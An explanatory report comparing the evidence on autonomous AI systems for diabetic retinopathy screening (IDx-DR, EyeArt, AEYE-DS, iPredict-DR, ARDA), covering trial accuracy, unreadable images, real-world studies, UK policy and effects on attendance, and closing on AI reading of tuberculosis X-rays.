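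Missing results could matter more, because 40 of the 892 people who completed the procedures had no complete grading from the reading center. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the readers would have contradicted the software on all 40, giving a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%. The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes the calculation differently, with 35 people who all had the disease. A sensitivity of 80.7% is below the 85% bar, although its confidence interval stays above 75%. The worst case is extreme, and nothing suggests that the software was wrong about all of these people.

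Another 33 people had a grading but no result from the software, and 10 of them had the disease. The FDA instructs clinics to send such patients to an eye care provider, so it makes more sense to count them as referrals than as missed cases. On that basis, the system would have referred 183 of 208 people with the disease (88%) and not referred 556 of 644 without it (86%). A clinic that follows the instructions therefore loses no sensitivity, but sends a few more people without the disease to a specialist.

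The 73 people without a full set of results differed from those in the main analysis. Nearly half (48%) had a lens that was clouded or that the readers could not grade, compared with 10% in the main analysis. They were also older, with 48% aged 65 or over, compared with 31%. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the main one. Abràmoff and colleagues report that race did not differ significantly between the groups, but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives only about a 0.1% probability of a gap this large arising by chance. The cause is unclear, because the 73 include both people whose reference photographs failed and people whose photographs the software rejected.

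IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff founded the company. Both facts are reasons for caution, but the trial had unusually strong protections against interference. The investigators discussed the endpoints and statistical tests with the FDA. One contractor managed the data and monitored the sites. Another locked the software before the first participant enrolled and denied IDx access to the software, images and results until the trial ended. IDx therefore could not have adjusted the threshold after seeing early results or dropped patients with unfavorable results. It did influence the trial's design, including who could take part.

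### Why the laboratory figure was 97%

An almost identical version of the software had earlier reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected lower sensitivity in the clinic and suggest three reasons for it.

The trial differed from the laboratory study in three ways. First, its reference standard was harder to match. In the laboratory study, experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analyzed. If disease lay outside the frame, or was swelling visible only in stereo, the experts could not see it either, and the study did not count it as missed. The trial used wider, stereo photographs as its reference, which showed such cases. Second, beginners took the software's photographs in the trial, while professionals took the reference photographs. Third, the trial followed everyone who enrolled, so its patients and images were less likely to be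 unrepresentative.

Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed. The first seems the most important for reading other studies, because it changes what the percentage means. The laboratory figure is how often the software agreed with experts about diseased photographs, while the trial figure is how often it found diseased eyes, which is what a patient cares about. Even so, 87% compares well with the 33% to 73% that Abràmoff and colleagues cite from earlier studies of ophthalmologists examining the eye directly.

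IDx-DR has been updated since the trial, but the main evidence for it is still the same. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces the summary of a 2022 clearance for a version with a new image-quality algorithm. The manufacturer tested this version on the stored photographs from 2017 and enrolled no new patients for the accuracy figures. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity was 90.1%. Of 850 people, the new version could analyze the first photographs of 552, compared with 533 for the old version, and the final photographs of 809, compared with 819.

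### EyeArt

The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt from the Californian company Eyenuk, in August 2020. EyeArt also uses two photographs per eye. It reports on each eye separately and gives a second result for retinopathy that threatens sight.

Its trial enrolled 942 people at 15 centers, of which six were in primary care, six were in general ophthalmology and three were specialist retina clinics. Eli Ipp and colleagues published the trial as *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021). According to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*, sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was 96% and specificity was 88%, above the preset targets of 90% and 82.5%.

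The figures that supported the clearance are a little lower. Innolitics' *EyeArt* reproduces the FDA summary, which covers only 655 of the participants. To match the people who would use the product, the analysis excluded 122 participants from the retina clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy, among others. Pooling the summary's four subgroups gives a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. These figures are probably lower because patients at retina clinics tend to have more advanced disease.

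The subgroup closest to ordinary screening had only 45 patients, all from primary care, who enrolled before the trial allowed sites to select higher-risk patients. EyeArt found all 11 diseased eyes in this subgroup, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 74%. In the larger primary care group, for which sites could select higher-risk patients, it found 92 of 99 diseased eyes.

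EyeArt's percentages are per eye, whereas IDx-DR's are per person, and this makes EyeArt's specificity look higher than it would per person. A false alarm in either eye leads to a referral for a healthy person. At a specificity of 86.3% per eye, specificity per person would be 86% if false alarms always affected both eyes, and 74% if they occurred independently. The real value is probably in between. Sensitivity tends to be higher per person than per eye, because a person with disease in both eyes needs only one positive result to be referred.

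### AEYE-DS

AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye, centered on the macula (the central part of the retina). The FDA cleared it for a tabletop camera in November 2022 and for a handheld one in April 2024. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports the three pivotal studies behind those clearances. Dvey-Aharon and several co-authors work for the manufacturer, AEYE Health.

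The paper's title refers to more than 1,200 patients, but that total counts some people twice. The first study enrolled 531 people and used the tabletop camera. In the second, operators photographed 317 of those people with the handheld camera. The third enrolled 362 new people, so the three studies cover about 890 individuals.

In the first study, AEYE-DS found 53 of 57 people with the disease (93.0%) and cleared 370 of 405 without it (91.4%), according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. The goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity were numerically close to those for IDx-DR, but AEYE-DS had to meet them with the lower end of each confidence interval (83.3% and 88.2%). The study did not selectively recruit people more likely to have the disease. About 12% of participants had it, half the share in the IDx-DR trial, so only 60% of the positive results were correct.

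The company also tested the software with two photographs per eye. With the second photograph, the software detected one more case, for a total of 54 out of 57, but it also raised 11 more false alarms, and its specificity fell short of the goal. Users can choose either method with the tabletop camera. At least for this software, one photograph appears nearly as good as two, and it saves time.

With the handheld camera, sensitivity was 92% in the second study and 93% in the third. According to the FDA summary from Innolitics, sensitivity in the third study fell to 90% when the reference standard included the OCT scans. Results also varied slightly more between operators with the handheld camera. Three operators got the same answer for 95% of participants with it, compared with 98% with the tabletop version.

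Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present AEYE-DS as more accurate than IDx-DR and note that both used the same tabletop camera. The evidence that AEYE-DS is more sensitive is weak. Only 57 participants had the disease, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity is wide (83% to 97%) and overlaps most of the interval for IDx-DR. If the two systems were equally sensitive, a gap of this size would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The practical advantages of AEYE-DS are clearer. Imageability was above 99% in all three studies, and only about 10 to 12% of participants needed dilating drops.

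### The newest system

The FDA has since cleared one more system, iPredict-DR from the New York company iHealthScreen, in July 2026. Its trial enrolled 922 people, and the main analysis covers 871. According to the FDA summary from Innolitics, the software detected the disease in 184 of the 215 people who had it (85.6%) and correctly gave a negative result for 602 of the 656 who did not (91.8%). The operators photographed everyone without pupil-dilating drops, and 99.1% of participants still got a result. The analysis counted people as having the disease if their reference photographs were ungradable, which may have lowered the measured sensitivity somewhat.

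The table compares the pivotal studies. The EyeArt percentages are pooled from the four subgroups in its FDA summary.

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, tabletop | AEYE-DS, handheld | iPredict-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision | April 2018 | August 2020 | November 2022 | April 2024 | July 2026 |
| People enrolled | 900 | 942 (655 in FDA analysis) | 531 | 317 of the same people; 362 new ones | 922 |
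| Photographs per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 (2 optional) | 1 | 2 |
| Reference standard | Wide stereo photographs, three readers; OCT analyzed separately | Wide stereo photographs, two readers and an adjudicator | Wide stereo photographs and OCT, three readers | Wide stereo photographs and OCT, three readers | Wide stereo photographs and OCT, three readers |
| Results counted by | Person | Eye | Person | Person | Person |
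| Share with disease | 24% | 14% | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 92%; 93% | 85.6% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 94%; 89% | 91.8% |
| Imageability | 96.1% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 99%; 99% | 99.1% |

The newest product, which came eight years after IDx-DR, has about the same measured accuracy. That is enough for a 510(k) clearance, which does not require an improvement. The table is a poor guide to which system is best, because each company tested its own software on its own participants, and the share with disease varied twofold. The two trials with the lowest sensitivity also had the highest share of people with disease, so severity alone does not obviously explain the ranking, but the mix of early and advanced cases could still have differed. A fair ranking would require running all four systems on the same patients.

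## How accurate are the eye-screening systems in routine use?

EyeArt is the best system for comparing trial results with ordinary practice, because researchers have tested it in many places. *Diagnostic Accuracy of EyeArt for Fundus-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies with 162,695 examinations. The studies looked for "referable" retinopathy, which in screening research usually means disease that needs a specialist. Sensitivity was 95% (95% confidence interval 92% to 97%) and specificity was 81% (74% to 87%).

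In the FDA's analysis of EyeArt's pivotal trial, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity was 86.3%. Sensitivity was therefore about as high outside the trial as in it. Specificity may have been slightly lower outside the trial, although the trial figure is within the confidence interval of the pooled one. If 10% of patients have the disease, about 36% of positive results are correct at the lower specificity, compared with 43% at the trial's.

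Wang and colleagues found that specificity varied slightly with the vendor's involvement in a study. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, a study of more than 100,000 visits with manufacturer staff among its authors, reported a specificity of 91.1%, ten points above the pooled figure. But its sensitivity, 91.3%, was lower than the pooled figure, and it tested an older version of the software. A different operating point could produce both differences, so the higher specificity is only weak evidence of bias.

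Unreadable photographs are a bigger problem for the pooled figures. Studies defined "unreadable" differently and often did not explain how the software handled these photographs, according to Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025), a summary of the meta-analysis for clinicians. Most of the studies also came from high-income countries.

### Checking the results in India

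Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA) system has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Google, checked its accuracy after it went into use. About once a quarter between 2019 and 2023, they drew a random sample of photographs from 45 sites, totaling one photograph from each of 4,537 patients. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph.

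Among readable photographs, ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded the four missed cases as moderate, which still leads to a referral, so it referred all 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease. With a sample this small, the true share of such patients it fails to refer could still be around 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the program has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this serious, so a 2% failure rate would mean it did not refer about 450 others. The software failed to refer 3.7% of cases in a broader category that includes macular edema.

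The study included only photographs on which the three graders reached a consensus, which probably excluded some of the hardest ones. The software's role also varied by site. At the large hospitals an ophthalmologist examined every patient, and at the rural vision centers one reviewed cases remotely. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photograph and the software without a full eye examination.

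### Photographs the software cannot read

The accuracy figures from India leave out the many patients whose photographs could not be graded. ARDA could not grade 947 of the 4,537 photographs (20.9%), and the ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%). ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. Its developers had set a strict quality check to make its results more accurate on the photographs it accepted.

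In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, with rounded percentages close to those in India, 100 have sight-threatening disease. The software cannot read the photographs of 21% of people with the disease and 21% of those without it. On the readable photographs, its sensitivity is 96% and its specificity is 95%, so it finds 76 of the 79 people with the disease and clears 675 of the 711 without it. The results for the whole group depend on what happens to the 210 people whose photographs it cannot read.

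| | Unreadable left out | Unreadable counted as referrals | Unreadable sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% (76 of 79) | 97% (97 of 100) | 76% (76 of 100) |
| Specificity | 95% (675 of 711) | 75% (675 of 900) | 96% (864 of 900) |
| Positive predictive value | 68% (76 of 112) | 30% (97 of 322) | 68% (76 of 112) |

Counting unreadable photographs as referrals lowers the apparent specificity from 95% to 75%, although the software is the same. The 75% is the specificity on readable photographs (0.95) multiplied by the share of healthy people whose photographs are readable (0.79). The middle column applies to the program in India, which refers patients with unreadable photographs. English evaluations use the same rule. For example, Heydon, Egan and colleagues grouped technical failures with positive results in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm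 for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*. The last column shows what a clinic risks if nobody follows up patients with unreadable photographs.

Many studies report only the equivalent of the first column. *Automated diabetic retinopathy detection in smartphone-based fundus photography using artificial intelligence* left out 5 of 301 patients because cataract, bleeding inside the eye or other cloudiness had spoiled their photographs. The number is small, but bleeding inside the eye can be a complication of proliferative retinopathy. Berrada and Crenier reported 98.7% specificity and 88.9% sensitivity for an AI system in a Belgian endocrinology clinic, but those figures cover only 353 of the 405 patients screened.

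The share of unreadable photographs depends heavily on how a clinic takes them. In 2026, Hunfeld, Tayar and Paul, of the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, reported on 875 patients whom trained assistants had photographed for IDx-DR. The software could not analyze the photographs of 26.1% of the patients, and the assistants could not get an image through undilated pupils for 10.5%. Success depended on who operated the camera, the size of the pupils, and the patient's age and eyesight. When the photographs were good, the software's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4%.

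In the pivotal trial of IDx-DR, about 4% of patients ended up without a result, but 24% had needed drops to widen their pupils. A clinic that skips the drops could therefore get usable images from a much smaller share of patients than the trial did. Drops help when a small pupil lets too little light into the eye, but they don't stop a cataract from scattering the light.

Results for the same product can also be much better. *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* (Seminara, 2022) summarizes a review of 1,052 patients at the Mayo Clinic, where IDx-DR had been added to an existing telemedicine program. The review found no false negatives, and image quality was excellent even without dilating drops.

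The camera also affects how many patients get a result. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that using a handheld camera on undilated pupils lowers the share of gradable images by about 20%. In *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026), a novice used a newer tabletop camera to photograph 256 patients at an endocrinology clinic. AEYE-DS gave a result for 95.7% of them without dilating drops. That is a good rate for a beginner, but the companies behind the same software and camera had advertised results for 100% of patients, as Medical Economics reported in *Autonomous solution doesn’t require dilation in vast majority of cases*.

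The study by Gil and colleagues provides much less evidence about accuracy. The software flagged 76 patients, or 31% of those with a result, compared with 19% in its first pivotal study. More disease or more false alarms could explain the difference. Only 34 of the 76 had a follow-up examination at the hospital's own retina clinic, and 4 of those needed treatment. The clinic referred only patients with positive results, so the study cannot show how many cases the software missed.

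### Several systems on the same patients

A study of one product in one place cannot separate the effect of the product from that of the place. Lee, Blazes and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by running seven algorithms on photographs of US veterans, and found wide differences between the algorithms. An evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), lists one of the seven, "G", as at least matching human graders in both sensitivity and specificity. But the 2021 study did not reveal which company had made which algorithm, so a clinic that wanted to buy G could not identify it from the paper.

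*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that names the products. Eight of the 25 invited companies took part. The makers of IDx-DR, ARDA and iPredict did not, so EyeArt was the only one of the four FDA-authorized systems included. Companies that expected poor results may have stayed away, so the systems tested could be better than average.

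The researchers ran the eight systems on photographs from 201,438 screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had trained its software on these photographs or had access to the human grades. The reference standard was the final human grade for the worse eye. A result counted as positive if the system found any retinopathy or could not process the photographs.

| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Flagged without referable disease | Flagged when humans found the images unreadable |
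|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 96% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 77% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. Human graders judged the photographs from about 5,600 visits unreadable, and the English program sends such patients for further review. MONA cleared nearly two-thirds of these visits. Some of the photographs may have been good enough for software, but nobody can confirm that from the photographs alone. A high imageability figure can therefore mean either good photographs or a lenient quality check.

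All eight systems found at least 95% of proliferative disease. The large differences in their overall sensitivity come mainly from patients with only mild retinopathy but signs of disease at the macula, who made up 76% of referable cases. MONA found about 80% of these cases and 98% of the more advanced ones. In a clinic where half the referable cases were advanced, its overall sensitivity would be 89% instead of 84%. A trial and a screening program can therefore get different results from the same software just because their mix of cases differs.

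EyeArt's specificity in London was about 60%, far below the 81% in the meta-analysis. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a positive case. The American trials counted ETDRS level 35 as more than mild, but the English program classes levels 20 to 35 as background retinopathy, which needs no referral unless the macula is affected. So flagging a level 35 eye is correct in an American trial but may be a false alarm in London. But EyeArt also flagged 26% of visits with no retinopathy. Six of the eight systems had a second operating point that raised fewer false alarms but found less referable disease.

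The London reference standard makes the software look more accurate than it is, as did the one in IDx-DR's laboratory study, because the graders looked at the same flat photographs as the software. On the other hand, the London graders knew how well each patient could see, and the software did not. Flagging everyone whose vision was 20/40 or worse raised the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems from 84% to 87% and the lowest share of visits flagged from 23% to 35%.

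Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the software did at least as well as the first human grader on moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, but this depends on how the human is scored. The first graders classified 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable but saw some retinopathy in 98.4%, and in England any retinopathy sends a case to a second grader. The higher figure is the fairer comparison for software that decides which cases people see. By that standard, only NEC and EyeArt beat the first graders on both proliferative disease and the stage before it. The human figures are probably a little too high, because the first grader's verdict was often also the final one.

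### Ethnic group and age

For the more advanced stages of retinopathy, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. It also raised fewer false alarms among Black patients (38%, compared with 54%), so the same threshold seems to have worked like a higher one for Black patients. EyeArt's sensitivity was about 98% in both groups, but its false-alarm rate was 48% in Black patients and 36% in White patients. OphtAI was less sensitive in Black patients and also raised slightly more false alarms, a combination that a shifted threshold cannot explain.

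EyeArt's extra false alarms would mainly take up graders' time in a program like England's, but in a primary care office they would send more healthy Black patients to a specialist.

Age had a larger effect. Among patients without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 56% of those aged 75 or over and 32% of those aged 30 to 44. MONA's sensitivity was 76% in the older group and 89% in the younger group. Human graders also missed more disease in older patients. Over a longer period at two London centers, the first human grader classified 99% of active proliferative cases as referable in people under 30 and 92% in people aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils are the likely reason.

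### Scotland and England

Scotland has used automated grading since 2011. Its screening program takes one photograph of each eye and uses drops only when small pupils make the image inadequate. Software called iGradingM examines the photographs first. If it finds no retinopathy, no human grader needs to look at them, which makes this a form of autonomous rule-out. It passes photographs with any sign of retinopathy, and those it cannot grade, to a human grader, who sends abnormal or unreadable cases to a second grader. The second grader passes anything beyond mild disease to a third.

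In England, a person still looks at every set of photographs. The first grader sends on all cases with retinopathy or unreadable images, plus a random 10% of the normal ones, for further grading. In 2024 the National Screening Committee received a proposal to replace this grader with software and keep the 10% sample. The sample would let the screening program estimate how much disease the software was missing.

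The London results suggest that the eight systems could reduce visits needing human grading by 26% to 77%. MONA would save the most work, but it missed about 16% of referable disease. EyeArt would remove the need for human grading in about half of visits and miss under 2% of referable disease. Most of the missed cases were not urgent. Among patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system cleared between 5 and 24 who needed an urgent referral for retinopathy.

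In the committee's evidence review, only some systems met the criteria for accuracy. The reviewers picked out EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC for sensitivity comparable to that of human graders, including across age and ethnic groups. Because all three were less specific than human graders, the reviewers thought the systems might be better suited to choosing which cases the first human grader reads, as in Scotland. If software replaced that grader, the second graders would receive many more normal photographs, and the reviewers wanted the effect on those graders' work to be measured.

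The criteria for effectiveness and value for money were not met. The reviewers found no British cost-effectiveness study published since 2020, and the studies of effects on patients and services came from Spain and the United States. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the committee does not currently recommend automated grading, but the new review supports testing it in the National Health Service. A public consultation on the evidence closed on August 3, 2026, and the existing position stands until the committee issues a new recommendation.

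## Should the machine be compared with an expert or with no examination at all?

The British reviewers compared software with human graders because Britain already has graders. In the United States, a person with diabetes usually has to make a separate appointment with an optometrist or ophthalmologist, and many never go. Abràmoff and colleagues report that under 50% of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, with no improvement in 15 years. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) cites rates of 50–60% for people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for those over 65, and 30–40% in smaller health systems and poor urban populations.

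The usual way to judge the software is to ask whether it matches a specialist on the same image. Another is to ask whether more disease is found and treated across a whole population, including people who would otherwise have had no examination. Software that doesn't match the specialist can still do the population a lot of good.

### The arithmetic of attendance

A simple formula shows why:

disease treated = cases × attendance × sensitivity × completed follow-up.

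Attendance is the share of people with the disease who get examined, and completed follow-up is the share of people with detected disease who then receive specialist care.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people with more-than-mild retinopathy, a specialist who detects 95% of cases but sees only 40% of patients would find 38 cases (100 × 0.40 × 0.95). A machine in the primary care office that detects 87% of cases, as IDx-DR did in its trial, and examines 90% of patients would find 78 (100 × 0.90 × 0.87). The machine would miss 12 of the people it examined, compared with 2 for the specialist, but the specialist would never see the other 60 people.

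Missed follow-up can erase this advantage. The specialist's patients are already in an eye clinic, so for simplicity we can assume that all 38 get the care they need. The machine's 78 patients still have to get to an eye clinic.

| Flagged patients who reach a specialist | Cases treated, of 100 | Attendance the machine needs to match the specialist's 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78 | 44% |
| 64% | 50 | 68% |
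| 50% | 39 | 87% |
| 35% | 27 | Impossible |

The last column shows the break-even attendance, which is the specialist's result (0.38) divided by the product of the machine's sensitivity and its follow-up rate. At 90% attendance, the machine outperforms the specialist service only if at least 49% of the people it flags reach a specialist. The comparison also depends on how bad the existing service is. If the machine's follow-up rate is 64%, a specialist service would match it by raising its own attendance from 40% to 53%.

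All of this assumes that the machine replaces the specialist for everyone, which is probably the wrong way to use it. If the 40 people who already see a specialist keep doing so, and the machine examines only the other 50 it can reach, then with 64% follow-up, 66 cases are treated instead of 50. A clinic that moves patients who reliably attend onto software replaces an examination by someone who can arrange treatment with one that may not lead to treatment.

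The formula leaves out false alarms. If the 100 cases are among 1,000 people with diabetes, the specialist has to examine 400 people to find 38 cases. At 90% specificity, the machine would refer 159 people, 78 with the disease and 81 without it, plus anyone whose photographs it could not read. So even with many false alarms, the machine could reduce the number of specialist appointments and free time for patients who need follow-up.

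### How sensitive is the specialist?

The 95% sensitivity assumed for the specialist in the example may be too high. Abràmoff and colleagues cite sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists. At those rates, the specialist would find between 13 and 29 cases, not 38.

The 33% comes from Pugh and colleagues (1993), who studied 352 patients, some of them from a veterans' hospital clinic in 1988 and 1989. The 34% comes from a study of 197 patients by Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues (2002), *The sensitivity and specificity of single-field nonmydriatic monochromatic digital fundus photography*. In both studies, ophthalmologists examined the eyes through widened pupils, and the reference standard was stereo photographs of seven areas of each retina. The comparison with the IDx-DR trial is fair in that the trial's reference photographs covered an equivalent area and Lin and colleagues used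 the same threshold for referral, ETDRS level 35. The 73% comes from a 2004 paper by Lawrence on two digital-video imaging systems. That paper used the clinical examination itself as one of its reference standards.

A difference in specificity complicates the comparison. The ophthalmologists' specificity was 99% in the 1993 study and 100% in the 2002 one, compared with about 90% for IDx-DR. They hardly ever raised a false alarm, so they were working at a much stricter operating point than the software, which explains part of the gap in sensitivity. Lin and colleagues also found that the ophthalmologists mostly missed early retinopathy, which usually needs closer monitoring rather than immediate treatment, so their low sensitivities overstate the danger to patients' sight. The examinations are also decades old, and none of these studies tested IDx-DR and an ophthalmologist on the same patients.

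The figures are good evidence that a single direct examination detects early retinopathy poorly, and that "as good as an ophthalmologist" is a less demanding standard than it sounds. But the evidence is weak that the software is better at finding retinopathy that threatens sight. A full examination can also reveal eye diseases that the software was not built to report.

### Does attendance rise?

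*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomized trial at two sites of the Johns Hopkins pediatric diabetes center in Baltimore. The researchers enrolled 164 patients aged 8 to 21 who had no known diabetic eye disease and had not had an eye exam in the previous six months. They assigned 81 to an immediate IDx-DR exam and referred the other 83 to an eye care provider, with a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered and a handout on how to get one.

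All 81 patients in the software group completed an exam. In the control group, 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months, excluding one patient who had joined another eye study. The 100% rate was almost guaranteed because the exam took place at the enrollment visit, among people who had just agreed to take part. But examining patients while they are already at the clinic is the purpose of putting a camera there, and only 6 of the 170 eligible patients declined. The 22% rate is more surprising, since the researchers had expected about 60%. It may slightly understate normal attendance, because a patient whose last exam was seven or eight months earlier might reasonably have waited.

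The software flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the control group's 22%, but the flagged patients had just heard that they had an eye disease, while the control group had heard only that they were due for a check.

The number of cases found is a better test. A retina specialist reviewed the software's photographs and found no missed cases and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. None of the 18 control patients who went to an eye appointment had it. The software group therefore had about 10 detected cases and the control group had none, although the groups were nearly the same size. If the patients with the disease followed up at the same 64% rate, about 6 of the 10 saw an eye care provider.

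The numbers are small, and the setting was favorable. Young people rarely need dilating drops, the participants received a $25 gift card and a parking pass, and some already knew the system from an earlier study. IDx-DR is not authorized for anyone under 22, and it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the healthy patients. Abràmoff, whose company makes the system, co-wrote the paper.

Johns Hopkins Medicine began to install IDx-DR in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Huang and colleagues compared the share of adults with diabetes in routine care who had any eye exam, by software or by an ophthalmologist, in 2019 and 2021. Each year included more than 17,000 patients.

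| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics that installed the software | 46.1% | 54.5% |
| Clinics without it | 40.4% | 40.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, attendance rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with the software than at the others (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, it rose by 13.7 points at the clinics with the software and fell by 4.9 points at the others.

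The study was not randomized. The two years it compares fall before and after the worst of the pandemic's disruption, and some clinics may have recovered faster than others. Even so, the control clinics make the result fairly convincing. The gain is much smaller than in the worked example. Nearly half of the patients at clinics with the software still had no eye exam in 2021, although some of those clinics may have had the software for only part of the year. At 87% sensitivity and 64% follow-up, a rise of 7.6 percentage points in attendance would mean about four more cases treated per 100.

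### Do the flagged patients reach a specialist?

Huang and colleagues did not measure follow-up after a positive result. A later study from the same institution, by Leong, Liu and colleagues, looked at patients who arrived at its eye institute between August 2020 and September 2022. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that of 3,745 adults who came for a retinopathy evaluation, 3,352 had a conventional referral from their primary care provider and 393 came through the software. African American patients made up 64.9% of the software group and 44.4% of the conventional group.

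According to the university, all 3,745 patients had already attended the center. Without the number of people who were referred but did not attend, nobody can calculate an attendance rate for either route. News coverage has still treated the data as evidence that the software gets more people to a specialist. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access*, for example, describes the 3,745 as patients "referred" to the center and concludes that attendance appears to rise for some groups.

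The difference in racial makeup may also partly reflect which clinics had the software. In Huang and colleagues' data for 2021, Black patients made up 47.5% of patients at those clinics and 32.5% at the others. After the researchers used statistical matching to make the groups more alike, attenders referred by the software were still 15% more likely to be African American. This is encouraging about who benefits, but it does not give a value for the follow-up term in the formula.

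*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies that measured follow-up. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend their specialist appointment after AI-assisted screening as under existing arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The results varied greatly between studies, and Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low. In the two studies that compared AI screening with routine referral of everyone with diabetes, one of them ACCESS, attendance was about 37 and 42 percentage points higher with AI. In the four that compared it with human grading of photographs, the difference was 12 to 24 points.

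One of those four, a randomized trial in Rwanda by Mathenge and colleagues (2022), isolated the effect of reporting results faster. The same software selected 275 patients who needed a referral. Half heard the result immediately, and the others heard three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. At those rates, 40 of the 78 cases that the machine finds in the worked example would reach a specialist with immediate results, instead of 31 with delayed results.

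*Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (Dow et al., 2023) compared two workflows in the San Francisco Bay Area: one based on IDx-DR, which returned results within 48 hours, and one based on human grading, which took up to a week. Leigh and colleagues report that 35.5% of patients in the IDx-DR workflow attended the university's eye institute within 90 days, compared with 12.0% after human grading. The software nearly tripled follow-up, but 35.5% is below the 49% that the machine needs in the worked example. The true rate may have been higher, since these figures leave out appointments elsewhere.

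No study described here measured whether patients kept more of their sight. Channa, Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence screening in preventing vision loss from diabetes*, estimated this with a model. Over five years, 1,535 people per 100,000 would lose vision with AI screening, compared with 1,625 with referral to an eye care provider. That reduction of about 6%, or 27,000 people across the United States, is much smaller than a doubling of detected cases might suggest. Abràmoff is one of the model's authors. Among the factors a health system could change, patients' adherence to treatment had the largest estimated effect.

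### X-rays with no radiologist to read them

In tuberculosis screening, there is often no one available to read the X-ray. According to *Bridging the analog divide* (2026), 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024 and 1.23 million died, while treatment reached an estimated 78% of those who needed it. More than 60% of people with the disease report no cough. A chest X-ray can detect many of these cases, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists.

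In March 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" for chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation also covers triage, or deciding which patients at a health facility need a tuberculosis test. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

The software scores each X-ray, and the screening program chooses the threshold above which a person goes on to further tests. The software does not diagnose tuberculosis. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that a laboratory test has to confirm the disease, so positive results get an independent check. A person whose X-ray scores below the threshold may go home without anyone having looked at it. In that respect, the software works as an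 autonomous rule-out.

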